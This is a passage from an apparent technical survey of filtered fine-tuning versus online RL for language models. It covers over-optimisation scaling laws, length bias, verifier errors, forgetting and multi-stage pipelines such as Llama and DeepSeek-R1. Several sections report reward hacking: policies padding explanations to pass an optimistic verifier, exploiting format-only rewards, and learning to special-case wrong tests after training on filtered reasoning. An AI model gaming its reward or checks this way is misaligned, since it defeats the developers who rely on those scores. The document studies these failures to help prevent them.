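With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score, measured from its starting value, closely followed

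$$R_{\text{best-of-n}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. ($\beta$ is not the KL coefficient here.) Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for RL. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, best-of-n peaks at a divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000.

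PPO moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n for the same change in gold score. A policy can drift in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score, so this greater distance does not show that PPO exploits the proxy more. The two methods look much more alike when gold score is plotted against proxy score. PPO at first had a larger gap between the two scores, but later reached a higher gold score than best-of-n.

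A filtered run may over-optimise less than an RL run only because it optimises less, so these results don't show that filtering resists over-optimisation better. Best-of-8 limits how far the policy can move in one round, and in practice fine-tuning often recovers only part of the gain from selection, as in RAFT. More rounds weaken this protection, as in ReST, where human raters preferred the version with a single Grow step.

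In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty did not help PPO reach a higher gold score at a given divergence. It made the policy stop moving away from the initial model sooner, much as ending the run early would have. They caution that this finding may depend on their hyperparameters.

A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a smaller policy and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, so it did not over-optimise more. The reward model's size and training data mattered more than the policy's size. Larger proxy reward models gave better gold scores, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons did not.

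### How far more preference data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on what a given number of comparisons can achieve. Let true quality be normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy whose divergence from the starting policy is at most $D$ nats can improve quality by at most

$$\frac{D}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2} \quad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

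The smallest value of this expression is $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$, at $t = \sqrt{2D}/\sigma$. The preference data set a second limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ outputs, and only a share $p$ of these is relevant to any one prompt. Choosing among them can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. Together these give

$$\text{gain} \;\leq\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Moving further than about $\log(pM)$ nats from the starting policy therefore adds risk without raising the limit on quality.

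Aouad and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They used each proxy to select among up to 8,192 outputs per prompt, scored the selected outputs with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, and recorded the highest gold score for each proxy. The peak gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only 25%, though the fitted curves also include a constant.

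The growth is slow, but its exact form is less certain. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The experiment used best-of-n and reweighted stored samples to imitate KL-penalised RL, so it did not train a policy by either fine-tuning on selected outputs or online RL.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that over-optimisation under best-of-n was worse when the reward model was trained on noisy labels or less data. In some cases the proxy matched the gold model so poorly that true reward fell as soon as selection began.

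### Offline contrastive training

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality with contrastive losses such as DPO. The paper measured quality by win rates as judged by GPT-4, and Gao and colleagues' formula for RL fitted the results well.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) explains why stored data make over-optimisation worse. When the policy is close to the reference model, the DPO loss is approximately the sum of two terms. One widens the gap between preferred and rejected outputs, and the other depends on the square of that gap. The squared term acts as a KL penalty if the pairs come from the current policy. If they come from the reference model, the squared term no longer works as a penalty once the policy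 has moved away, and it can raise the probability of outputs that nobody has compared. Weighting each pair by how likely the current policy is to produce it restores the penalty, and Nguyen and colleagues report less over-optimisation with a clipped version of these weights.

The SFT loss has no such squared term, so this explanation does not apply to filtered fine-tuning. It does give another reason to refresh the data in DPO.

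### Length bias

Length is one of the easiest features for a reward model to overrate. According to Gao and colleagues, if longer answers are always better in the comparison data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, even beyond the point where it helps. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

Even a moderate correlation between score and length makes the selected outputs noticeably longer. If the correlation is 0.4 among outputs for the same prompt, best-of-8 selects outputs that are 0.4 × 1.42 = 0.57 standard deviations longer than average. With a standard deviation of 50 tokens, that adds 28 tokens per output in the first round. Some of the extra length may be useful detail, so the developer needs to compare long and short outputs of similar quality before calling it bias.

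In the 2024 study of contrastive losses, adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models held closer to the reference model, relied more on simple features such as length.

A policy can also exploit a flaw without writing more. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model to name the features behind a decision, and automatically checked whether those features were sufficient to determine it. The policy learned to pad its list with extra features, which made the list trivially sufficient. One explanation cited eight features when only three determined the decision. The word count stayed ordinary, so monitoring length would not have revealed the problem.

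### Refreshing the reward model

As training changes the policy, its outputs become less like those the reward model learned from. Developers can respond by collecting new judgements on current outputs and updating the reward model. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) found early evidence that this updating helps. In three of the video games it studied, a frozen reward model led to much worse play than one updated during training.

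Refreshing helps because optimisation makes a flaw more common and therefore easier to correct. In the flattering-phrase example, 10,000 random pairs of outputs from the starting model include about 200 where only one output has the phrase. After one round of best-of-8, 10,000 pairs from the new model include about 1,300. If annotators ignore or dislike the phrase, the reward model has many more examples to learn this from.

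Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for RL. Suppose the developer refreshes the reward model so that training consists of $k$ equal stages, each covering a distance $d/k$. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d \log k.$$

The last term is the benefit of refreshing, which grows slowly with the number of stages. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when stages become very short.

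In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested refreshing with GRPO on two tasks without automatic checkers. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment research experiments. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert, giving detailed written feedback and a score. Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The table gives the share of these gains that cheaper graders recovered.

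| Grader used in training | Stories, Qwen3-8B | Plans, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model with a fixed prompt | 8% | 39% |
| Weaker model, rubric revised after new expert feedback | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Weaker model, fine-tuned repeatedly on new expert feedback | about 80–100% | 100% |

The fixed grader's figures are from the best checkpoint before the expert's score began to fall. Revising the rubric more than once brought little improvement. Fine-tuning the grader matched the results of direct training with a third as many expert judgements for stories and a tenth as many for plans. For stories, as little as a twentieth of the judgements used in direct training was enough for about 80% of the gain. A grader fine-tuned only on the expert's scores, without the written reasons, was much easier to exploit.

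The fine-tuned graders had already learned from the expert before RL began, so the table's results reflect both starting with a better grader and refreshing it. The expert was a language model, and real experts may disagree with one another more. Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse, which is a reason to check quality during training and not only at the end.

In filtered fine-tuning, the gap between rounds is a natural time to update the reward model. After annotators judge the newest outputs, the developer can update the reward model and rescore the candidates before the next training step. Developers can also pause online RL to update the reward model, as Ye and Benton did in their runs.

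### When a verifier misses the mistake

Policies can exploit flaws in verifiers too. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with online RL to answer questions about charts. When the reward checked only the format of the answer, reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value but accuracy to only 1.1 times. Rewards that took the answer itself into account produced more than four times as much accuracy per unit of reward.

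Replacing a weak check with a stricter one can be difficult. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, 150 steps of training against an exact check of the explanation raised the true score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 over two runs. With a reward based only on the final outcome, 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal, and the true score drifted down to 0.714.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that the training record alone cannot expose such errors. The record contains prompts, outputs, verdicts and quantities derived from them. When the verifier passes an answer, the record is the same whether that answer is right or wrong. Detecting the error therefore requires another source of information about correctness, such as a person or an additional test.

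### Whether reading the data prevents reward hacking

Filtered fine-tuning lets people inspect and clean the training set before the model learns from it, as the RAFT paper did with replies containing emojis.

Reading a sample works well for flaws that are common and easy to recognise. A person who reads 100 of the kept outputs has a 63% chance of encountering a flaw that affects 1% of all kept outputs, and a 99.9% chance if it affects 7%. But the reader may still miss a confident false claim or an unnecessary item in a list, particularly if they do not know the subject.

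Removing every bad answer can still leave data that teach bad behaviour. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) demonstrated this with coding problems whose prompts included tests, one of which was wrong. A model could pass the wrong test only by writing a special case for it, which counted as a hack. The experiment went as follows:

1. Give GPT-4o-mini a system prompt telling it to pass the tests even if it has to write special cases. It hacked 28% of the time.
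2. Sample ten solutions per problem, select solutions that are not hacks according to a language-model judge, and check the result by hand.
3. Fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on the remaining 146 solutions, including their reasoning, without the system prompt that encouraged hacking.
4. Test the model on new problems of the same kind.

The model hacked significantly more often after training than before. When the same solutions were paired with the original system prompt during training, the hack rate fell.

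The reasoning in the filtered solutions probably explains the increase in hacking. Half of the solutions mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. The final code was honest, but the model had learned to think about the tests without being told to. Subliminal learning cannot account for the whole effect, because the data also increased hacking in GPT-4o, a different model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less after training, but still more than after training with the original prompt.

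The experiment did not include a model trained on the code alone, which would have tested this explanation more directly. It covered one small dataset and a multiple-choice variant of the same task. Its authors think the mechanism almost certainly does not cause hacking in current frontier models.

For ordinary filtered fine-tuning, the main concern is changing the prompt between generation and training. Filtering worked when the model was trained on the same prompt that produced the output, as it is in most loops. A developer who generates data with a special instruction and removes that instruction before training should inspect the reasoning as well as the answer, and measure the unwanted behaviour after training.

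### Forgetting other skills

Training a model on one task can weaken skills that the task does not use. Comparisons of SFT with RL often use fixed outputs from another model for SFT, so they are poor evidence about training a model on its own selected outputs. Two studies with verifiers distinguish between these two kinds of training data.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings each for GRPO and for SFT on answers from outside the model. Among models with similar accuracy on the new task, those trained with GRPO, without a KL penalty, kept almost the same scores on six older benchmarks, while those trained with SFT scored substantially lower than before.

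In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic. They compared GRPO with SFT on correct outputs from a 70-billion-parameter model and SFT on correct outputs from the starting model. The table combines findings from the two studies.

| Source of the training outputs | Learns from wrong outputs | Forgetting |
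|---|---|---|
| Another model, fixed | no | severe; larger than with the model's own outputs on instruction following |
| Outside models, fixed, with a contrastive loss | yes | similar to SFT on outside data |
| Starting model, sampled once | no | clearly more than GRPO for a similar gain |
| Current policy, new samples every epoch | no | substantially less than when sampled once |
| Current policy, new samples every update | no | similar to GRPO |
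| Current policy, GRPO | yes | little |

Sampling from the current policy explains the difference in forgetting between GRPO and SFT better than learning from negative examples does. On the science task, Shenfeld and colleagues found that training only on correct outputs, but resampling at every update, preserved old skills about as well as GRPO, whereas a contrastive loss on fixed data caused about as much forgetting as SFT. They note that this contradicts a concurrent paper that credited negative examples. Chen and colleagues also found that removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most cases.

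Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi_\theta$, measured on the new task's prompts, predicted forgetting across both methods. They sampled from the starting model and averaged $\log(\pi_0(y \mid x)/\pi_\theta(y \mid x))$, whereas the usual KL penalty uses the opposite direction and samples from the trained model. This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. Measures of how much the weights had changed were much worse predictors in the image experiment.

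In theory, filtered fine-tuning should change the policy less than these results suggest. Among all distributions that contain only correct outputs, the one obtained by discarding the policy's incorrect outputs has the smallest KL divergence from the policy, measured in the same direction as the usual KL penalty. A round of fine-tuning that learned this distribution exactly would therefore move the policy no further than needed to eliminate incorrect outputs. In practice, training repeats a few samples per prompt, which can pull the policy towards those particular texts. This may be why training on a single set of the model's own outputs still caused forgetting.

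Chen and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$ reduced forgetting when the model trained on its own outputs, but accuracy on the new task stayed lower, even with ten epochs instead of two. Drawing new samples at the start of each epoch gave a better balance between forgetting and accuracy on the new task, and took much less computation than sampling at every update.

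Training on freshly sampled outputs does not always prevent forgetting when a reward model supplies the signal. In the chat experiments described earlier, online DPO used fresh outputs and still lowered mathematics accuracy. Both studies of forgetting used tasks with checkable answers and models of at most 8 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about long training runs against a learned reward.

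### New versions of the same task

A model may keep its other skills and still fail when the trained task changes slightly. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* with a card game in which the model combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

The models first had SFT on fixed examples and then PPO. Accuracy under the changed rule, in per cent, was:

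| Model | Best point during SFT | End of SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.52 | 8.97 | 15.38 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.67 | 17.09 | 19.66 |

Accuracy under the original rule kept improving throughout SFT, so it did not reveal the loss. PPO reversed most of the loss, though it somewhat reduced accuracy under the original rule. After very long SFT, PPO could not fully reverse the loss. Neither model did better after PPO than at its best point during SFT, so stopping SFT earlier might have avoided much of the loss.

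This evidence comes from an early draft and covers only one game, with low accuracies. The SFT training also used outside examples, so the results do not show that a filtered loop with fresh samples would generalise worse than PPO.

### Refusals and variety

Training a model for another purpose can change how often it refuses harmful requests. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in 80% of its outputs, but the reward model scores compliant answers one standard deviation higher on average. Best-of-8 would select a compliant answer 47% of the time, so one round of fine-tuning would reduce refusals to 53% if the model learned to match the selected outputs perfectly. A reward model that favours refusals could instead make the model refuse harmless questions that mention a sensitive subject.

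There is little direct evidence on how filtered fine-tuning and online RL affect refusals. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets in the average they used to measure forgetting, because fine-tuning often weakens safety behaviour. GRPO preserved that average better than SFT, but the average also covers mathematics and general knowledge, so it may not reflect a change in refusals. In the DPO experiments described earlier, safety depended on whose outputs the model trained on. None of these studies compares refusal rates after the two methods with the same reward model.

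Variety has to be tested separately because a reward model scores one output at a time. A policy that gives every user the same excellent story can earn a high average reward. Entropy collapse can cause this repetition in either training loop, and a better reward does not necessarily prevent it. Ye and Benton's models collapsed towards a few kinds of output when trained for long enough, even though the expert itself supplied the reward. Ye and Benton had to choose by hand when to stop those runs.

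### Evaluations that a reward score cannot replace

Asking people which answers they prefer is the most direct way to check a reward model that is supposed to represent their preferences. In a blind comparison, annotators see one answer from each model in random order, without knowing which model wrote which. A small number of comparisons can detect only large differences. With 100 comparisons and no ties, the 95% margin of error on the win rate is about 10 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55% requires about 780 comparisons.

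Human annotators also make mistakes. Gao and colleagues point out that annotators may choose an answer that only appears to do what they want, and optimisation can exploit this just as it exploits a reward model's errors. Annotators therefore need enough time and expertise to check the content of factual or technical answers.

The other evaluations cover problems that people may miss when they compare two answers:

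| Evaluation | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Scores from a reward model trained on different data | Exploitation of flaws specific to the training reward |
| Comparisons between answers of similar length | A preference for length that looks like better quality |
| A stricter check of outputs that passed the verifier | Wrong answers that earn full reward |
| Benchmarks for skills outside the training task | Forgetting |
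| The trained task with changed rules or wording | Learning that depends on the original format |
| Harmful requests, and harmless ones on sensitive subjects | Too few or too many refusals |
| Several outputs for each prompt | Loss of variety |
| Reasoning as well as final answers | Habits that an answer filter does not remove |

Developers should also run these tests on the starting model, since a low score may predate training. They should not use the test prompts or any independent reward model to select training data. If they use a test to choose the best of many checkpoints, the chosen checkpoint's score on that test will be too optimistic, for the same reason that best-of-8 overstates quality. They should therefore evaluate the final model on a test they did not use to choose it.

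## Using both methods in one training pipeline

Developers often run filtered fine-tuning and online RL one after the other. Filtered fine-tuning can come first, to prepare a starting policy for RL, or afterwards, to train another model on the RL-trained model's outputs. Some pipelines use it at both stages.

### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta trained five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat with human feedback, collecting new comparisons and improving the reward model along the way. Until version 4, it used only fine-tuning on outputs selected by the reward model. After that, it ran PPO on the fine-tuned model before sampling again.

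According to Meta, filtering explores more broadly because it tries K answers to each prompt where PPO tries one, while PPO explores more deeply because each answer comes from a policy that the previous step has just updated. Meta added that repeated filtering rounds make this difference smaller. This explains why Meta used both methods, but not why it added PPO so late. One plausible reason, though only an inference, is that PPO optimizes harder against the reward model, which was still improving with each batch of comparisons.

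The PPO stage was short, running for 200 to 400 iterations with 512 prompts each, or at most about 205,000 outputs. An iteration took about 330 seconds on the 70-billion-parameter model, so the stage took between 18 and 37 hours.

For the next generation, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta kept the filtering and replaced PPO with DPO. It ran six rounds of the following steps:

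1. Collect new human comparisons of answers from recent models, and train a reward model on all the comparisons so far.
2. Sample K answers to each prompt, usually 10 to 30, from the best model available, and keep the one with the highest reward.
3. Fine-tune the pre-trained model on these answers and other examples with the SFT loss.
4. Train the result with DPO, mainly on the newest comparisons.

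The fourth step trains with DPO on stored pairs, so it is not online RL. Meta tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. Using the newest comparisons kept the pairs close to what the current policy would write. Meta also added an SFT term on the preferred answer, with a weight of 0.2, partly to stop that answer's probability from falling.

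Hard prompts also dropped out of a production dataset during the development of Llama 3. Earlier Llama 3 models scored coding answers, giving one point for correctness and one for style, and Meta at first kept only answers that earned both points. Benchmark scores fell because this filter removed a disproportionate share of the difficult prompts. Meta then revised answers to the hardest prompts until they passed.

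### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, which learned to reason through RL alone, starting from a base model without any SFT. It solved problems well, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes four further stages that produced R1:

1. **Cold start.** DeepSeek sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. People and a language model rewrote them in a conversational style, and the base model learned from a few thousand of them with the SFT loss.
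2. **First RL stage.** GRPO drew 16 outputs for each of 32 questions per step. The rewards came from rules that check answers, plus a bonus for reasoning in one language.
3. **Filtered fine-tuning.** DeepSeek sampled several solutions per prompt from the RL-trained model and kept only correct ones. Rules checked most answers, and a language model compared others with the known solution. DeepSeek also removed reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which it added about 200,000 others, such as writing and factual questions, for a total of 804,745.
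4. **Second RL stage.** This lasted 1,700 steps. Scores from the preference reward models entered only in the last 400, because DeepSeek found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

The cold start is also a filtered stage that follows RL, since its solutions came from R1-Zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives its size as more than 100,000 samples, while DeepSeek's report gives thousands. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the model's reasoning, the third stage started again from the base model, not the RL-trained one. If so, the new model could acquire what the first RL stage had taught only through that stage's dataset.

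DeepSeek tested the model after every stage. The table gives scores for competition mathematics (AIME 2024), code editing (Aider-Polyglot), following precise instructions (IFEval), chat (AlpacaEval 2.0) and Chinese exam questions (C-Eval).

| Model | AIME | Aider | IFEval | AlpacaEval | C-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 12.2 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 92.8 |
| After the cold start | 59.0 | 6.7 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 85.7 |
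| After the first RL stage | 74.0 | 25.6 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 91.9 |
| After filtered fine-tuning | 78.1 | 44.8 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 86.4 |
| After the second RL stage | 79.8 | 53.3 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 91.8 |

The cold-start model scored 19 points lower than R1-Zero in mathematics but 25 points higher in following instructions. DeepSeek attributes the drop in mathematics to the small size of the cold-start dataset. RL then restored performance in mathematics, and fine-tuning on the large filtered dataset preserved it. Code editing improved by 19 points during that fine-tuning stage.

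These are scores before and after each stage, so they don't show what would have happened if DeepSeek had gone straight from the first RL stage to the second. DeepSeek attributes the third-stage gains in code editing and chat to the added general and software-engineering data, much of which did not come from the RL-trained model. The mathematics score is better evidence of the effect of the filtered outputs.

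### Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0

A 2026 model from Tencent follows a similar order and gives more of the reasoning behind it. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model that interprets images and plans actions for robots. It has about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. After pre-training, Tencent proceeded as follows:

1. Fine-tune on a broad set of direct answers, plus a few tens of thousands of checked examples with written reasoning.
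2. Run GRPO with 16 outputs per input. Most rewards came from automatic checks, many of which gave partial credit, such as for a predicted point close to the right one. A language model judged open-ended answers.
3. Take questions from the direct-answer set and draw four outputs for each from the RL-trained model.
4. Filter the outputs, leaving about one million examples with reasoning.
5. Return to the pre-trained checkpoint and fine-tune it on these examples together with the remaining direct answers.
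6. Train two copies of the result with GRPO, one on tasks with continuous rewards and one on tasks with right-or-wrong rewards, and merge their weights into a single model.

The filter in step 4 first requires the final answer to pass the check used in RL, with a threshold for each type of task. A language model then rejects reasoning that is repetitive, illogical or unconnected to the image. Finally, the filter favours questions on which the outputs agree, to let through fewer lucky guesses.

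The last test also favours easy questions. Suppose it required at least three of the four outputs to reach the correct answer. A question that the model answers correctly 90% of the time would pass in 95% of cases, while one that it answers correctly 30% of the time would pass in only 8%. The filter would keep fewer hard questions, but the reasoning it kept would be more trustworthy.

Tencent gives two reasons for sampling from the RL-trained model and fine-tuning a clean checkpoint on its outputs. First, extending reasoning to many more questions through RL takes a lot of compute, so Tencent used RL to create a good generator and then sampled widely from it. Second, fine-tuning the RL-trained model further would have preserved its narrow range of outputs, whereas a clean checkpoint could learn reasoning and direct answers together. Tencent judged that one pass through this cycle was enough.

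The finished model averaged 65.6 across 38 benchmarks, compared with 61.2 for the strongest model of similar size. The report has no ablation section, so it is unclear how much of this difference came from the filtered stage and how much came from the new data, the different backbone and the two RL stages.

### Giving RL a policy that sometimes succeeds

A weak starting policy gives GRPO few prompts to learn from. With 16 outputs per prompt, a policy that succeeds 0.1% of the time succeeds at least once on 1.6% of prompts. With batches of 32 prompts, that is about one useful prompt every two steps. If filtered fine-tuning first raises the success rate to 5%, 56% of prompts contain a success, or about 18 per step.

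Filtering can find rare successes on hard prompts if the developer samples many more outputs for them. If the policy never succeeds on a prompt, the developer needs outputs from another model or from people.

In the documented pipelines, the first stage often also sets the format of the output. R1-Zero shows that a strong base model can begin RL without SFT, and DeepSeek describes its reasons for the cold start as mainly product-driven. Tencent likewise used its small reasoning set to establish a format and left the depth of reasoning to later stages. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an eight-stage recipe that begins with SFT and ends with RL from human feedback. It gives the first stage more weight, crediting strong and varied SFT with eliciting much of the model's ability and setting the floor for RL.

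A developer can also use a trial RL run to improve the starting policy for the main run. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes adding successful outputs from trial RL runs to the SFT data.

### ReST-RL: filtering to choose where RL starts

Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *ReST-RL*, put filtering before GRPO without fine-tuning on the selected outputs at all. Their method, ReST-GRPO, trains models to write code, with the share of tests passed as the main reward:

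1. Sample 30 solutions to each problem from the current policy.
2. Drop problems on which the rewards hardly vary.
3. For each remaining problem whose best solution scores at least 0.9, cut that solution off after a randomly chosen line. Earlier cuts are more likely.
4. Run GRPO from the original problems and from these partial solutions, with the policy writing the rest each time.

When the policy starts from a partial solution, it has fewer steps left to get right on a problem it rarely solves from the beginning. It still has to generate those steps itself instead of imitating the stored ending.

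In a comparison on Llama-3-8B, both methods ran for 10,000 steps on what amounts to eight GPUs:

| | GRPO | ReST-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling before training (hours) | 0 | 10 |
| Total time (hours) | 260 | 219 |
| Total GPU-hours | 2,080 | 1,752 |
| Hours to a 6% improvement | 52 | 51 |
| Hours to a 9% improvement | 207 | 71 |
| Hours to a 12% improvement | more than 260 | 199 |

The initial sampling took less than 5% of ReST-GRPO's total time. GRPO and ReST-GRPO reached small improvements equally fast, and ReST-GRPO was faster only in reaching larger ones. GRPO seems to have held its 9% improvement only briefly, since Zhoubian and colleagues report 7.8% at the end of the run.

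In a second experiment, with 2,000 updates on Qwen3-8B, ReST-GRPO compared less favourably with GRPO on compute. It used 405 GPU-hours, 96 for the initial sampling and 309 for training, while GRPO used 410. But it generated 80.4 million tokens, compared with GRPO's 22.4 million, and ran the tests on 240,000 solutions, compared with 32,000. Its training stage took a quarter fewer GPU-hours than GRPO's despite generating slightly more tokens, so the amount of text doesn't explain the saving. Without that saving, the initial sampling would have pushed ReST-GRPO's total GPU-hours above GRPO's.

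ReST-GRPO passed 20.7% of the tests on a set of 500 programming problems, compared with 18.0% for GRPO. Only removing uninformative problems gave 19.3%, and only using partial solutions gave 19.0%. These results show that sampling before RL can be worth the compute it uses. Zhoubian and colleagues compared their method with DPO on filtered pairs but not with SFT on filtered outputs followed by GRPO, so the results don't measure the value of a filtered fine-tuning stage.

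### Merging several specialists

RL on one kind of task can worsen a model's performance on another. Tencent found that training on tasks with right-or-wrong rewards encouraged longer reasoning, which slightly reduced precision on tasks such as locating a point. Some developers therefore train a separate specialist model for each domain and combine them afterwards. Filtered fine-tuning suits the combining step because it needs only text the specialists have already generated, so they don't have to run during training.

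*MintAct* (2026) uses both methods to train a model that operates phones, computers and websites. Its developers trained one RL specialist for each of four domains and had each specialist attempt the SFT tasks in its own domain. A strong vision-language model kept only the attempts it judged successful, which left about 37,800 for mobile, 21,000 for desktop, 7,000 for web and 24,000 for visual tools. The developers then fine-tuned the earlier SFT model on these attempts for one epoch with the SFT loss, drawing a quarter of the data from each domain. Training therefore uses each web example about 5.4 times as often as each mobile example, so the judge's mistakes on web tasks have more influence. *MintAct* reports a further improvement in all domains.

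The main alternative is on-policy distillation, in which the merged model generates outputs and a specialist supplies feedback on them. This trains the model on its own mistakes, but the specialists have to process its outputs during training. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists this way, after SFT and a general RL stage. In *Sage-A1.5* (2026), filtered demonstrations provide the starting policy, but most domain expertise comes from teacher feedback during a second stage, which also includes RL. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), which covers a recommendation model, describes trying both approaches to merging four RL-trained teachers.

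Training can continue after the specialists are merged. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes training RL specialists in seven areas, including mathematics, code and human preference, distilling them into one general model, and then training that model with further RL. These reports show that filtered fine-tuning is an established but not the standard way to merge specialists in 2026.

### Passing gains to smaller models

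DeepSeek trained smaller models on selected outputs from a larger one, as Meta had done for its smaller Llama 2-Chat models. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek used R1's 800,000 examples to fine-tune Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

The saving comes mainly from training on correct solutions. R1's dataset averages 5,355 tokens per example, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. By the earlier count of operations per token, training a small model on the dataset once takes as much arithmetic as having it generate and train on about 600,000 of its own outputs of the same length. But the small model would fail on many of the problems, while almost all of the large model's selected solutions are correct.

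The benefit depends on having a better model to learn from. In Meta's work on code for Llama 3, the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models improved significantly when they trained on a larger model's data. Training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own outputs did not help and sometimes made it worse. The largest model in a family has no larger one to learn from, so the filter has to supply information that the model's own outputs lack. Meta then added code analysis and unit tests, let the model revise programs that failed, and kept only the programs that passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and correct after revision.

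### Risks at each handover

A filtered model can be accurate but give RL little to learn from. Suppose two policies both answer 60% of attempts correctly. One solves every problem 60% of the time, and the other always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. With 16 outputs per prompt, the first policy produces both correct and incorrect answers to almost every prompt, while the second never produces both for the same prompt. GRPO needs that mixture to learn, so it could improve the first policy but not the second. This is an inference from how GRPO works and from the entropy collapse described earlier, since none of these pipelines tests a low-entropy start directly.

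Filtering after RL can also suffer from a lack of variety among the samples. Meta found that, after training with human feedback, Llama 2-Chat needed a temperature of 1.2 to 1.3 to get the best results from 10 to 100 samples, well above the usual range for filtering. Samples drawn at the old temperature would have been less varied.

| Handover | Risk | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning to RL | The policy repeats the same answers | Share of RL prompts with both passing and failing outputs |
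| Filtered fine-tuning to RL | Skills missing from the dataset weaken | The same wide set of benchmarks before and after the stage |
| RL to filtering | Samples are too similar for selection to help | Gap between the best and median scores at several temperatures |
| RL to filtering | Outputs that exploit the reward enter the dataset | Failure rate of kept outputs on a check that RL did not use |
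| Restart from a clean checkpoint | The dataset carries over only part of RL's gain | Success rates of the old and new models on the same prompts, grouped by difficulty |
| New reference model for the KL penalty | Total drift no longer appears in the KL figure | KL divergence from the original SFT model as well |

The last risk can arise within a single stage. In R1's first RL stage, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the KL penalty restarted from zero each time.

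The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) claims more broadly that separate SFT and RL stages let the bias from SFT grow too large, which reduces final performance. It describes methods that mix the two, such as one that returns briefly to SFT when accuracy is very low and then resumes RL.

R1's scores support this only in part. The final model regained the mathematics ability that was missing after the cold start, and it beat R1-Zero on AIME. But it scored lower than R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5 against 75.8), and on a Chinese mathematics competition (78.8 against 88.1). The two models' training differed in several stages, so the cold start may not be the cause. A developer who compared each stage only with the one before could miss such a loss, because both scores rose at nearly every later stage.

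### What remains undisclosed

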